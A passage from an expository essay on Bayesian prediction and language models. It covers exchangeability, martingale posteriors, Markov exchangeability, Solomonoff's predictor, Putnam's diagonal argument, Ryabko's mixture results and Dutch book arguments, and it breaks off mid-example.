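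The reversed rule does not produce an exchangeable measure, even though its predictions use only the counts. Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* that predictions can ignore the order of past items without producing an exchangeable measure. The next two items must also have the same joint probability in either order. After a single 1, Laplace's rule gives "1, then 0" a probability of 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6 and "0, then 1" a probability of 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6. Under the reversed rule, the two probabilities are 1/4 and 1/3. If both conditions always hold, swapping two neighbouring items never changes a sequence's probability. Repeated swaps can produce every reordering, so the measure is exchangeable.

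A simpler consequence excludes the reversed rule after two items. In a mixture of coins, the prediction p(1 | x) is the average of θ under the current weights, and the prediction after one more 1 is

p(1 | x1) = (average of θ²) / (average of θ).

The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so p(1 | x1) is at least p(1 | x). So in an exchangeable predictor, observing a 1 never lowers the probability that the next symbol is 1. Under the reversed rule, observing a first 1 lowers that probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

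### What is a martingale for every predictor and what is not

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Under any P, the probability of a fixed future event is a martingale. For example, under the reversed rule, the probability that the third item is 1 starts at 1/2, then becomes 5/12 if the first item is 1 and 7/12 if the first item is 0. These two values are equally likely and average to 1/2, as the law of total probability requires for every predictor.

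The next-item probability refers to a new event at each step. Before the second item arrives, it is the probability that the second item is 1, and afterwards it is the probability that the third item is 1. A predictor has the martingale property if its current next-item probability nevertheless equals the expected value of the following one. The calculation after a single 1 is short:

| After a single 1 | Laplace's rule | Reversed rule |
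|---|---|---|
| Current probability of 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Following probability if the next item is 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Following probability if the next item is 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected following probability | 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3 | 1/3 · 1/4 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 5/12 |

The reversed rule lacks the martingale property but, like every predictor, it is coherent. Given a 1 in first place, it assigns probability 1/3 to a 1 in second place and 5/12 to a 1 in third place. Someone who thinks that a surplus of ones tends to correct itself should give different probabilities to different places. A failure of the martingale property is therefore evidence against exchangeability but not against coherence.

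*One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) uses another fact that holds for every P. The forecast error (the item minus the probability given to a 1) has an expected value of zero at each step under the predictor's own measure. This requires neither exchangeability nor stationarity (the condition that every stretch of the sequence has the same distribution wherever it begins). The errors average out in the same way under the actual source's measure only if the forecasts are also correct for that source.

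Frequencies may not converge even when every forecast is correct. Suppose a coin's bias switches between 1/4 and 3/4, and each period between switches is ten times as long as the last. A forecaster who knows the schedule gives the right probability every time, but the share of ones keeps swinging between about 0.3 and 0.7. Lu calls exchangeability the clearest case in which forecasts and frequencies agree, because if the source is exchangeable and the forecasts are correct for it, both converge to the same θ.

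### Finite sequences and context windows

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence, and a language model has a limited context window. The model could continue indefinitely by using only its latest tokens, but it could not then be exchangeable and still learn from its context. If a predictor never gives an item probability zero and looks only at the latest m items, then for any two blocks a and b of m items, its prediction after ab depends only on b, and its prediction after ba depends only on a. Exchangeability requires these predictions to be equal, so every full window must lead to the same prediction. The long-run frequency is then certain in advance, the prior has all its weight on one coin, and the predictor learns nothing from its context. A model with a window can therefore combine exchangeability with learning only over sequences that fit inside the window.

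The theorem can fail for finite sequences. For example, someone draws both balls without replacement from an urn containing one black ball (1) and one white ball (0). The sequences 10 and 01 each have probability 1/2, so the measure is exchangeable, but no mixture of coins produces it. If θ is a coin's probability of giving 1, the average of θ² must be zero because 11 has probability zero, so all the weight is on θ = 0. But 00 also has probability zero, which puts all the weight on θ = 1. The measure also can't be extended to an exchangeable one on three items. At least two of three binary items must be equal, so some pair would have a positive probability of being equal. By exchangeability the first pair would too, but the first two items always differ.

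Larger urns come closer to coins. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 how close, in a finite version of the theorem. Suppose that P is exchangeable over sequences of length N, and consider only the first k items. There is then a mixture of independent draws that gives every event about those k items nearly the probability that P gives it, with an error of at most

k(k − 1) / (2N).

The reason again comes from comparing draws from an urn with and without replacement. If someone draws k balls with replacement from an urn of N, the chance that any ball comes up more than once is at most k(k − 1)/(2N). Given that no ball repeats, the draws have the same distribution as draws without replacement.

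With a window of 4,096 tokens, the bound is about 0.011 for the first ten tokens and 0.49 for the first 64. Beyond about 90 tokens it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. With a window of 128,000 tokens, that happens at a little over 500. Diaconis and Freedman have another bound that grows only in proportion to k, the number of initial tokens considered, but it also grows with the number of different items, so it suits coin tosses better than a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens. Both bounds describe the worst case, and a particular model may be much closer to a mixture. But even a model that is perfectly exchangeable throughout its window need not have a prior over coins that reproduces all its predictions there. For example, draws without replacement from an urn of known composition are exchangeable, but no prior over coins reproduces them, because each black ball drawn makes the next ball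 slightly less likely to be black.

### Markov exchangeability

Some predictors that are sensitive to order have a weaker symmetry, with a corresponding theorem. A measure is partially exchangeable when some reorderings of a sequence, but not all, leave its probability unchanged. The most useful case for sequences is Markov exchangeability. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) define it as the condition that two sequences have the same probability whenever they share the same first item and the same transition counts, which are the number of times each item immediately follows any given item.

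For example, suppose a predictor applies Laplace's rule separately to the items that have followed a 0 and to those that have followed a 1. It gives 010 a probability of 1/8 and 001 a probability of 1/12, so it isn't exchangeable. But it gives 1/24 to both 0010 and 0100, which start with 0 and contain the transitions 00, 01 and 10 once each. The reversed rule lacks even this symmetry, because it gives 1/20 to 0010 and 1/15 to 0100.

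Diaconis and Freedman also proved a representation theorem for such measures. If every item is certain to recur infinitely often, a measure is Markov exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains, in which the probability of each item depends only on the previous one. The prior is then over tables of transition probabilities. For the rule in the example, the two rows of the table have independent uniform priors.

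The theorem needs the recurrence condition. Suppose P gives probability 1 to the sequence 00111…, two zeros and then ones forever. No other sequence has the same start and the same transitions, so P is trivially Markov exchangeable. But a Markov chain that stays at 0 with probability q produces exactly two zeros with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, so no mixture of chains can give this sequence probability 1. As Aswadi and colleagues explain, the definition of Markov exchangeability also extends to longer memories by counting how often each item follows each block of k items.

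### Conditionally identically distributed sequences

Another way to weaken exchangeability is to keep only the martingale property. A sequence is conditionally identically distributed if, after any history, all future items have the same distribution. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) gives this definition and an equivalent one, that the predictions form a martingale. They are equivalent because the expected value of the next prediction is the current probability of a 1 two places ahead. If this equals the probability of a 1 in the next place after every history, then a 1 has that same probability in every later place.

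Every exchangeable sequence is conditionally identically distributed, but the converse is false. Exponential smoothing, which Dreassi and colleagues use as an example, starts at 1/2 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new item. If the fraction is one half, the prediction after a 1 is 3/4. It then moves to 7/8 or to 3/8, and

3/4 · 7/8 + 1/4 · 3/8 = 3/4,

as the martingale property requires. But the rule gives 110 a probability of 3/64 and 011 a probability of 5/64, since recent items count for more.

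Polson and Zantedeschi's different example does not work as they describe it. Their rule moves the prediction up or down by 1/8 after the first item, 1/16 after the second, and so on. Equal steps up and down cancel on average only if ones and zeros are equally likely. If the first item is a 1, the prediction becomes 5/8, or 40/64, and the expected next prediction is 41/64. Their conclusion is still correct, as exponential smoothing shows.

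The predictions of a conditionally identically distributed sequence are bounded martingales, so under P they converge to a random limit. David Aldous showed that this convergence makes the sequence asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that the distribution of the sequence from the nth term onward approaches that of an exchangeable sequence as n grows. If the sequence is also stationary, that distribution is the same for every n, so it must equal its limit and the whole sequence is exchangeable.

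The limit may be very different from what a user of the rule expects. Exponential smoothing with a fraction of one half moves the prediction halfway to each new item, so the prediction can settle only at 0 or 1. People use smoothing for data that keep varying, but under the rule's own P, the items eventually become all ones or all zeros with probability 1.

### Martingale posteriors

De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a prior exists but does not compute it. Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker turned the construction into a practical method in 2023. The statistician chooses a predictor and never writes down a prior. A computer then obtains a posterior by a procedure called predictive resampling. It draws the next item from the predictor's probabilities, appends it to the data, and repeats this many times. It then computes the quantity of interest, such as the share of ones, from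 the real and simulated items together. The distribution of this quantity over many such runs approximates the martingale posterior.

Suppose the data are a single 1 and the predictor is Laplace's rule. Each run is then a Pólya urn that starts with two black balls, for ones, and one white. Across runs, the final shares of ones have density 2θ, the same posterior that Bayes' rule gives from a uniform prior. More generally, Battiston and Cappello note that the martingale posterior is the same as the ordinary one if the predictor is exchangeable, by an argument that goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. If the predictor is only conditionally identically distributed, the two may agree only in the limit as the amount of data grows.

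The method also works on learned predictors. Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from coins whose biases came from a uniform distribution. When they had it continue an empty prompt many times, the distribution of the shares of ones was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. So they recovered both a prior and a posterior using only the network's next-item probabilities.

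A single prediction contains much less information about Π than the predictions over all histories. Polson and Zantedeschi give the example of four components, each of which fails with the same unknown probability θ, whose posterior mean is 0.1. If θ is certainly 0.1, all four fail with probability 1 in 10,000. If θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the probability is about 6.5 in 10,000. The prediction for one component is the same in both cases, but after one component fails, the probability that a second fails is 0.1 in the first case and 0.181 in the second. Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions is a fragile way to find out a model's posterior, since different posteriors can yield identical predictions. For binary exchangeable predictors, this is true of predictions at one point or along one record of data, but it cannot be true of predictions over all histories,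 because Π is unique.

### Which predictors qualify

Outside some well-known cases, it is difficult to write down predictions that satisfy exact exchangeability, as Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026) observe in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*. Much recent work therefore studies the weakest conditions under which a predictor has a martingale posterior. *TabMGP* (2025), whose predictor is a transformer for tabular data, requires only that the predictions converge under P. The martingale property is sufficient for this convergence but not necessary, so *TabMGP* acknowledges that the name "martingale posterior" is something of a misnomer.

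Battiston and Cappello give a checkable condition for asymptotic exchangeability. It uses the gap, after each history, between the probabilities for the next item and those for the item after it. If these gaps, added up over the whole sequence, have a finite expected total, then the predictions converge and the sequence is asymptotically exchangeable. Battiston and Cappello show that two kinds of predictor can satisfy the condition: those based on kernel estimates, which smooth the observed data points into a continuous distribution, and an online version of random forests, a standard machine-learning method.

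The reversed rule satisfies it too. If p is its probability for a 1 after n items, the gap is

|1 − 2p| / (n + 3),

which is 1/12 after a single 1, in line with the 1/3 and 5/12 found above. Since 1 − 2p is the surplus of ones over zeros divided by n + 2, and the surplus is typically no larger than the square root of n, the gaps shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The reversed rule therefore has a martingale posterior for the long-run frequency of ones. It puts all its weight on 1/2, before any data and after any data. As a statement about the limit this is correct, but nobody could learn from it that the rule gives a second 1 a probability of 1/3.

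Dreassi and colleagues object to the weight that statisticians place on asymptotic exchangeability, because a sequence can approach independent draws from a fixed distribution while being, in their words, "anything but i.i.d." In another of their examples, two predictors' predictions become indistinguishable, but their probability measures remain different. The binary version compares Laplace's rule with the rule that predicts the relative frequency of ones so far. After n items, their predictions differ by at most 1/(n + 2). But Laplace's rule has a uniform prior over the coin's bias, while the frequency rule's prior allows only a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails.

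A formula such as the frequency rule can serve as a predictor, in which case it determines its own P, or as an estimator for data from some other exchangeable source. Dreassi and colleagues trace some of the confusion to this double use. The frequency rule is a good estimate of a coin's bias, but a formula induces a prior only when it serves as a predictor, and that prior is over coin biases only if its P is exchangeable. Anyone who infers what a network "believes" from its outputs has to decide whether those outputs are predictions or estimates in this sense.

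Predictors that learn by gradient steps face a further difficulty because their estimates usually depend on the order of the data. In the one-number network from the previous section, each step x − p(1) has an expected value of zero under the network's own probabilities, so the logit ℓ is a martingale. The prediction is a curved function of ℓ, so it is not quite a martingale. After a 1, it is 0.622, and its expected next value is 0.617. Agnoletto and colleagues avoid the order-dependence in regression by using recursive least squares, a classical method that updates a fitted line one observation at a time and reaches the same line in any order. The sequence of observations that their predictor implies is still, in general, only asymptotically exchangeable.

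### When order carries information

Ordinary text is far from exchangeable. An exchangeable model would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same probability, along with every other ordering of those words. It could learn from context only by revising its estimates of how often each token occurs. A Markov exchangeable model could also learn how often each token follows another, but it would still produce very poor text. A good language model has to violate both symmetries, so neither theorem provides a prior that reproduces its predictions on text.

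This isn't unique to language. Carnap's methods treat 00001111 and 10101010 as the same evidence, four ones among eight items, because he did not assume that the items come in any order. Solomonoff did assume an order, and Sterkenburg notes that the two sequences should then presumably lead to different predictions. Whether to ignore order depends on the source of the data. For Friedman's urn, the rule that gives the exact chances fails every symmetry in this section except the asymptotic one.

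Exchangeability is more plausible for larger units. A prompt may contain a list of input-output pairs in which the order within each pair matters but the order of the pairs does not. Aswadi and colleagues study one task in which the exchangeable items are such pairs, generated by a linear relation whose coefficients the model has to infer. De Finetti's theorem then applies to the pairs, and the prior is over relations between input and output. Even then, exchangeability depends on where the list comes from. The order of the rows in a table of experimental results may not matter, but in a log of daily temperatures the latest entries best predict tomorrow's temperature, so a model trained on many such logs should give them more weight.

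## The view that the content lies in which hypotheses get prior weight

On this view, the informative part of a Bayesian description is the list of hypotheses that have prior weight. A mixture dominates every such hypothesis, and this limits its regret. The converse also holds, even if nobody built the predictor as a mixture. Suppose P dominates Q, so that for some c between 0 and 1

P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every finite x.

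Now define

R(x) = (P(x) − c · Q(x)) / (1 − c).

Domination ensures that R is never negative. R gives the empty sequence (1 − c)/(1 − c) = 1, and R(x0) + R(x1) = R(x) because P and Q both add up in this way. So R is a sequence measure, and rearranging its definition gives

P = cQ + (1 − c)R.

P is therefore a mixture in which Q has prior weight c. Because P dominates Q, its regret against Q, log(Q(x)/P(x)), is at most −log c. Conversely, if the regret never exceeds b bits, then P(x) ≥ 2^−b · Q(x), so some description of P gives Q a weight of 2^−b. P's maximum regret against Q thus determines the largest weight that Q can have in any Bayesian description of P.

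For example, after n ones and no zeros, Laplace's rule gives another 1 the probability 1 − 1/(n + 2). A quicker rule gives it 1 − 1/(n + 2)², and switches to Laplace's rule for good once a 0 appears. Let Q be the hypothesis that every item is 1. On a run of ones, the two rules have these regrets against Q:

| Ones so far | Regret of Laplace's rule (bits) | Regret of the quicker rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
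| 1 | 1.00 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 |

The quicker rule gives a run of n ones the probability (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so the rule dominates Q with c = 1/2. No hypotheses appear in its formula, but we can still calculate R. For a run of n ones, R is 1/(n + 1), and for sequences that contain a 0, R is twice the quicker rule's probability. These are the probabilities that Laplace's rule gives, so the quicker rule is an equal mixture of "always 1" and Laplace's rule.

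Laplace's rule on its own gives a run of ones a probability that falls to zero as the run gets longer, so no description of the rule as a mixture of hypotheses gives "always 1" any prior weight. This is a claim about how the rule performs, and it isn't true of every rule. Calling Laplace's rule Bayesian doesn't describe its performance, because any rule could be called Bayesian.

Giving a hypothesis positive prior weight is enough to bound the regret against it, but a predictor can do well without this. Laplace's uniform prior gives zero weight to each single bias, including 1/2. Its regret against the fair coin is 3.0 bits after 100 tosses with 50 ones, and 6.3 bits after 10,000 tosses with 5,000 ones. The regret grows without limit, but the regret per toss goes to zero. The prior matters even when the hypotheses are the same. A prior that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1 predicts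 a one with probability (n₁ + 1/2)/(n + 1), and its regret after a thousand ones is 5.8 bits, compared with 9.97 for Laplace's rule.

### A limited budget of weight

"P gives Q weight c" is equivalent to "P never loses more than −log c to Q", so someone who holds the deflationary view could reply that the first only restates the second. But the Bayesian form makes it easy to see a constraint on predictors. Two hypotheses are distinguishable if some event has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. If P gives weights c₁, c₂, … to hypotheses that are all distinguishable from each other, the weights can't add up to more than 1, because P gives at least c₁ to the first hypothesis's event, at least c₂ to the second's, and so on. So there can be at most eight such hypotheses to which a predictor never loses more than 3 bits. Reconstructing a prior afterwards, as in Albert's argument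 that Bayesianism is empty, doesn't raise this limit.

The whole prior is still not unique. The quicker rule gives weight 1/2 to "always 1", 1/2 to Laplace's rule and, trivially, 1 to itself. Each is the largest weight that hypothesis can have in any description of the rule. The weights don't all come from the same description, so they need not add up to 1.

For a trained network, the weight of a particular Q is easier to bound from above than from below. If the model's log loss on a single text is 20 bits higher than Q's, Q's weight is at most about one in a million. A small gap on the available texts doesn't establish that the weight is large, since the gap might be larger on the next text. If we consider only sequences that fit in the context window, every model that never gives a token probability zero dominates every Q with some constant c > 0, so only the size of c is informative.

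### Solomonoff's predictor

If the content lies in the hypotheses, we still need a way to choose them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a search for the class of hypotheses for which assuming that the source belongs to the class is least restrictive. Solomonoff looked for this class among the things a computer can generate.

His definition uses a computer that reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits that it can't erase. The computer is universal, which means that it imitates any other machine of this kind if the input begins with a code for that machine. We feed it fair coin tosses. The probability that its output begins with x is

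M(x) = Σ 2^−length(ρ),

where ρ runs over the shortest inputs that make the output begin with x, leaving out any input that only extends another. If there are two such inputs, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits, then M(x) = 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. The predictor's probability for a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x).

M is a semimeasure rather than a sequence measure, which means that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). The sum can fall short because the computer may write x and then run forever without writing anything else. M is also only semicomputable. A program can run all inputs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have produced x so far. This total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is.

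*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses interpreting the lost probability as the chance that the sequence ends. It also discusses a reading in which the predictor is a practical way to pool predictions, without assuming that any of the hypotheses is true.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the functions M, one for each universal computer, are exactly the mixtures of all semicomputable semimeasures with positive semicomputable weights. One half of the proof is short. Every input that produces output consists of a code for some machine i followed by an input for that machine, so the sum for M splits into

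M(x) = Σᵢ 2^−length(code i) · Mᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, fed coin tosses, writes x first. These Mᵢ include every semicomputable semimeasure (apart from the value at the empty sequence). For the other half, one starts with the weights and designs a universal computer that has them. A weight of 5/8, for example, is 1/2 + 1/8, so that machine gets one code of 1 bit and another of 3 bits.

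A semimeasure can dominate all the others without belonging to this class. Wood and colleagues construct a semicomputable example that gives the two possible first items probability 1/2 each, so no probability is lost. No mixture of all the semicomputable semimeasures can do this, since some of them stop before producing any item. The subtraction that produced R above fails here because R would have to gain probability where Q loses it.

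### The argument for Occam's razor

Advocates of Solomonoff's predictor use it to defend Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, predictors of this type favour simple sequences, because M(x) is larger if shorter inputs produce x. Second, they are reliable. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the source is semicomputable, the predictor's total expected excess loss over an infinite sequence is at most −log of the source's weight. For a source with a 20-bit code, this total is at most 20 bits, so the predictions must converge to the source's probabilities. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to lead generally to the truth.

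Sterkenburg uses the representation theorem to restate both steps. A predictor of this type gives prior weight to all effective sources and nothing else, so it is built on the assumption that the source is effective. The second step also requires an effective source. The conclusion is then that predictors built on this assumption are reliable if it is true, which makes the argument circular as a justification of Occam's razor. The bound comes from domination and does not depend on simplicity. For example, a prior that put half its weight on a sequence with no program shorter than a billion bits would lose at most one bit on that sequence.

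The bound is tighter for simple sources, whose weights are larger, and defenders might cite this in reply. But weights that add up to 1 must become small along any infinite list of hypotheses, so every such prior favours the beginning of some list, and the universal computer determines which list. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares "all zeros" with "ten zeros, then ones". The first has the shorter program in an ordinary programming language, but the second could have the shorter program in a language that includes it as a basic operation. After ten zeros, predictors based on the two languages may then disagree about the next item.

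The connection with length isn't essential either. In Sterkenburg's generalised version of the theorem, we can replace the fair coin with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability, and the class of predictors stays the same. If the input comes from a coin that lands 1 three times in four, the four-bit input 1111 has probability 0.32 and the two-bit input 00 only 0.06. A shorter input can therefore be less probable than a longer one, but domination and the regret bound still hold.

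### Putnam's diagonal argument

Effectiveness is a strange assumption about the world. The statistician M. J. Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, statisticians' computational limits did not apply to nature. Sterkenburg finds effectiveness more natural as a limit on prediction methods. If people can use only computable predictors, then a mixture of all of them would never do much worse than any method anyone could use, but this mixture is not itself computable.

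Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963 as a criticism of Carnap. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each item is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2, choosing 0 if both 0 and 1 qualify. Laplace's rule produces 010101…, and the reversed rule produces 000000…. Since the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. The predictor loses at least one bit on every item, while the hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty loses nothing. The regret after n items is therefore at least n bits, so the predictor gives this computable hypothesis no weight.

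A language model with fixed weights is also a computable predictor. If it has a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and we always choose the token to which it assigns the lowest probability, it loses at least 13.3 bits per token. It never learns the pattern, although a program containing a copy of the model could print the sequence. The same construction works on any network trained to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, the type of system that *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies, so every such network fails to predict some computable sequence. That sequence is tailored to the model, however, so the argument is not evidence of a similar failure on ordinary text.

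Solomonoff's predictor avoids Putnam's conclusion because it is not computable. M is semicomputable, but predictions are ratios of values of M, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that these are not even semicomputable. If we could approximate the predicted probabilities from below, we could write 1s until the approximate probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would favour the wrong symbol infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences. The predictions are only limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to them, but the estimates may move away from the correct value along the way.

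Semimeasures are not needed to achieve this much. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures* calls a mixture of all computable measures "incomputable", as Putnam's argument requires, but a suitable version of the mixture is limit-computable. No algorithm can list the computable measures, because it can't tell which programs define one. A construction from the recent literature avoids this problem by turning every program into a computable measure. It treats the program's outputs as ever narrower ranges for the probabilities of finite sequences, and checks that the ranges are consistent. If the program fails a check or stops producing output, the construction completes the finitely many ranges it has to a measure in a fixed way. Programs that already compute a measure keep it. The result is only limit-computable because no algorithm can always tell whether a program has stopped producing output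 for good.

A weighted average of these measures is a genuine sequence measure that dominates every computable measure. So a predictor can cover the same computable sources as Solomonoff's without losing probability, and its predictions are no harder to compute. This answers part of the objection about computability and makes Solomonoff's choice of class seem less inevitable. But neither predictor can be used in practice. Anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the algorithm at some point, and if a computable rule determines when to stop, Putnam's argument applies to the resulting forecasts.

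### Convergence or computability

Neth argues that the replies to the two best-known objections to Solomonoff's predictor conflict. One objection is that the choice of universal computer is arbitrary. Defenders can reply that all versions of M dominate one another, so their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. The other objection is that M is not computable, to which they can reply that computable approximations exist. Neth's reason for seeing a conflict is that an approximation people can use is a computable measure, so it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they converge.

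Neth supports this with a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one measure gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared data move the two towards maximal disagreement about some event. For example, Laplace's rule and the quicker rule polarise if all the items are ones, and the quicker rule initially gives this a probability of 1/2. After n ones, the quicker rule gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to every later item also being 1, while Laplace's rule gives this probability zero at every stage.

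Their predictions for the next item still converge, since both approach 1. Polarisation in this sense can therefore be limited to predictions about the infinite future, which matter less for forecasting than Neth's discussion may suggest. But next-item predictions can also remain different. For example, on the sequence 010101…, an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that generates this sequence comes to give each next item a probability near 1, while Laplace's rule alone stays near 1/2. Both are computable, and by Sterkenburg's argument about approximations, each would count as an approximation to M for some universal computer.

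One could require all acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that they would then all exclude the same computable sequences from the outset, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff wanted to avoid. One could also treat M as one's real prior and the approximation as a tool for calculating with it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a person or a machine can have an uncomputable prior. The doubt seems justified for a trained network, at least if its prior is whatever determines its predictions, because a finite computation produces those predictions.

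### When the source is among the hypotheses

A prior can give positive weight to every computable measure, because there are only countably many, but not to every possible bias of a coin, because there are uncountably many. Ryabko studies how well mixtures over an arbitrary set C of measures can predict, and defines a predictor's loss as its expected log loss minus that of the source generating the data.

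Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, supposes first that the source belongs to C. For any predictor at all, there is then a mixture of countably many members of C whose loss after n items, on every source in C, is at most

8 log n + O(log log n)

above that predictor's. The second term grows even more slowly than the first. After a million items the first term is about 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per item. The theorem needs no conditions on C, and it resembles the complete class theorems of decision theory.

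Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, had already proved that a countable mixture attains the best worst-case average loss in the long run. An example in the paper shows how countably many hypotheses can replace uncountably many. Each member of C predicts one fixed sequence with certainty, and C covers every sequence in which the share of ones tends to 1/3. A coin with bias 1/3, which is not in C, has an average loss of 0.918 bits per item on each of these sequences, and no predictor has a better worst case.

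The mixture does well because at every length some hypotheses with enough weight still agree with the data. About 2^(0.918n) segments of length n have a share of ones close to 1/3. For each of a growing series of lengths, the prior spreads some weight evenly over enough members of C to match all such initial segments. Whatever the true sequence is, the members that agree with it so far have a combined weight of about 2^(−0.918n), so the mixture's loss is about 0.918n bits. The mixture doesn't dominate most of the infinite sequences, because they have no weight of their own.

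These results guarantee that a suitable prior over C exists, but not that every prior over C is suitable or that the loss per item goes to zero. For example, suppose C has one member for each sequence of ones and zeros in which the share of items that differ from the one before tends to 1 in 100, and each member predicts its sequence with certainty. No predictor then has a worst-case average loss below 0.081 bits per item, because the changes can come anywhere and their timing carries that much information.

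### When the source is outside the set

If the data may come from anywhere and the aim is a small regret against each member of C, a mixture still succeeds when C is countable. For example, if the kth member has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the regret against the tenth is at most log 110, or 6.8 bits, on any sequence. But for uncountable sets, Ryabko (2016) proves in *Things Bayes can't do* that every mixture over C can fail even when another predictor succeeds.

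The proof uses three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. As before, consider the sequences of zeros and ones in which the share of ones tends to 1/3 (at a specified rate). Each sequence y has an expert that gives 1 probability 1/3 and 0 probability 2/3 as long as the data agree with y. After the first disagreement, it always predicts 2 with certainty. C is the set of these experts. If the data follow y, its expert loses about 0.918 bits per item.

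The coin with bias 1/3 does as well as the best expert on each of these sequences. To cover all other data, Ryabko mixes this coin in equal parts with a uniform guess over the three symbols and a mixture of hypotheses that predict some finite beginning followed by 2s forever. For any source, this predictor's regret against every expert is sublinear, meaning that regret per item goes to zero.

A mixture over C does much worse. If the data so far are x, all the experts whose sequences do not begin with x have already been wrong, and they contribute nothing. The rest all give x the probability that the coin gives it, so

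P(x) = (coin's probability of x) · (prior weight of experts whose sequences begin with x).

The first factor adds about 0.918 bits per item to the loss. The second adds at least as much on average over the sequences, because the prior has to divide its weight among about 2^(0.918n) different beginnings. The total is about 1.84 bits per item, which is twice the loss of the right expert and more than the 1.58 bits per item lost by guessing uniformly among the three symbols. The regret is about 92 bits after 100 items and grows linearly.

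This does not contradict the universal representation, because Ryabko's successful predictor is Bayesian too. Its prior puts weight on the coin, the uniform guess and the hypotheses that end in 2s, none of which is in C. Like every predictor, it also has a prior over fixed sequences. The theorem excludes only priors over C. Ryabko adds that the failure isn't limited to Bayesian methods, since other standard ways of combining experts also penalise each expert when there are many others. Here the experts already give the data so little probability that any penalty makes the combined predictor fail.

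The set in the proof is artificial, and Ryabko knows of no general test for which uncountable sets have this defect. The practical advice in the 2019 paper is to choose a set large enough to contain the source, even if the best achievable loss per item is then above zero, and to treat whatever is unknown about the source as arbitrary. But if so much is unknown that C contains every binary sequence, the best worst-case loss is one bit per item, which a predictor can achieve by always assigning probability 1/2 and learning nothing.

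## The view that coherence is a standard predictors are pushed to meet

A predictor can be coherent even if its prior contains only poor hypotheses. Some people think coherence still matters, because an incoherent system accepts avoidable losses and gains nothing in return. If so, any process that rewards success should push systems towards coherence, whether or not anyone designed them to be Bayesian. This view relies on two betting arguments, one from Bruno de Finetti and one from David Lewis and Paul Teller, and on the statistician Abraham Wald's theorem about decisions.

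### Bets at one time

De Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), identified a person's probability for an event with the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. In the earlier example of rain at 0.7 and no rain at 0.4, she would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return 1. If her prices added to less than 1, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from her. The Dutch book theorem shows that every violation of the probability axioms exposes her to a sure loss of this kind.

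John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If all the prices come from one distribution P, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. Each bet has an expected net payoff of zero under P, so the total does too, and a quantity with an expected value of zero can't be negative in every case.

The argument from these theorems to a standard for beliefs needs further premises. The person must be willing to take either side of a bet at her price, value money linearly, and accept bets together if she accepts each one alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. She might accept either of two bets that each cost 2 dollars, but not both. A person can also refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek emphasises that prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain, if the other party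 takes the opposite side.

Many philosophers read the sure loss as a sign of inconsistent evaluations, whether or not anyone places the bets. That reading may suit a theory of rationality, but it does little to support the prediction that optimisation will remove incoherence, because optimisation responds to losses that actually occur.

### Bets over time

The argument so far concerns prices quoted at one time. It doesn't require an agent to conditionalise on what she learns, as *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) stresses. Lewis devised a separate argument for conditionalising, and Teller was the first to report it, in 1973.

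Take a forecaster whose prices today follow Laplace's rule. She gives probability 1/2 to the first item being 1 and 1/3 to the first two items both being 1, so her probability for a second 1 given a first is 2/3. But she plans to switch to the reversed rule once the first item is in, and will then price a second 1 at only 1/3. Today, a bookmaker sells her three tickets at her own prices:

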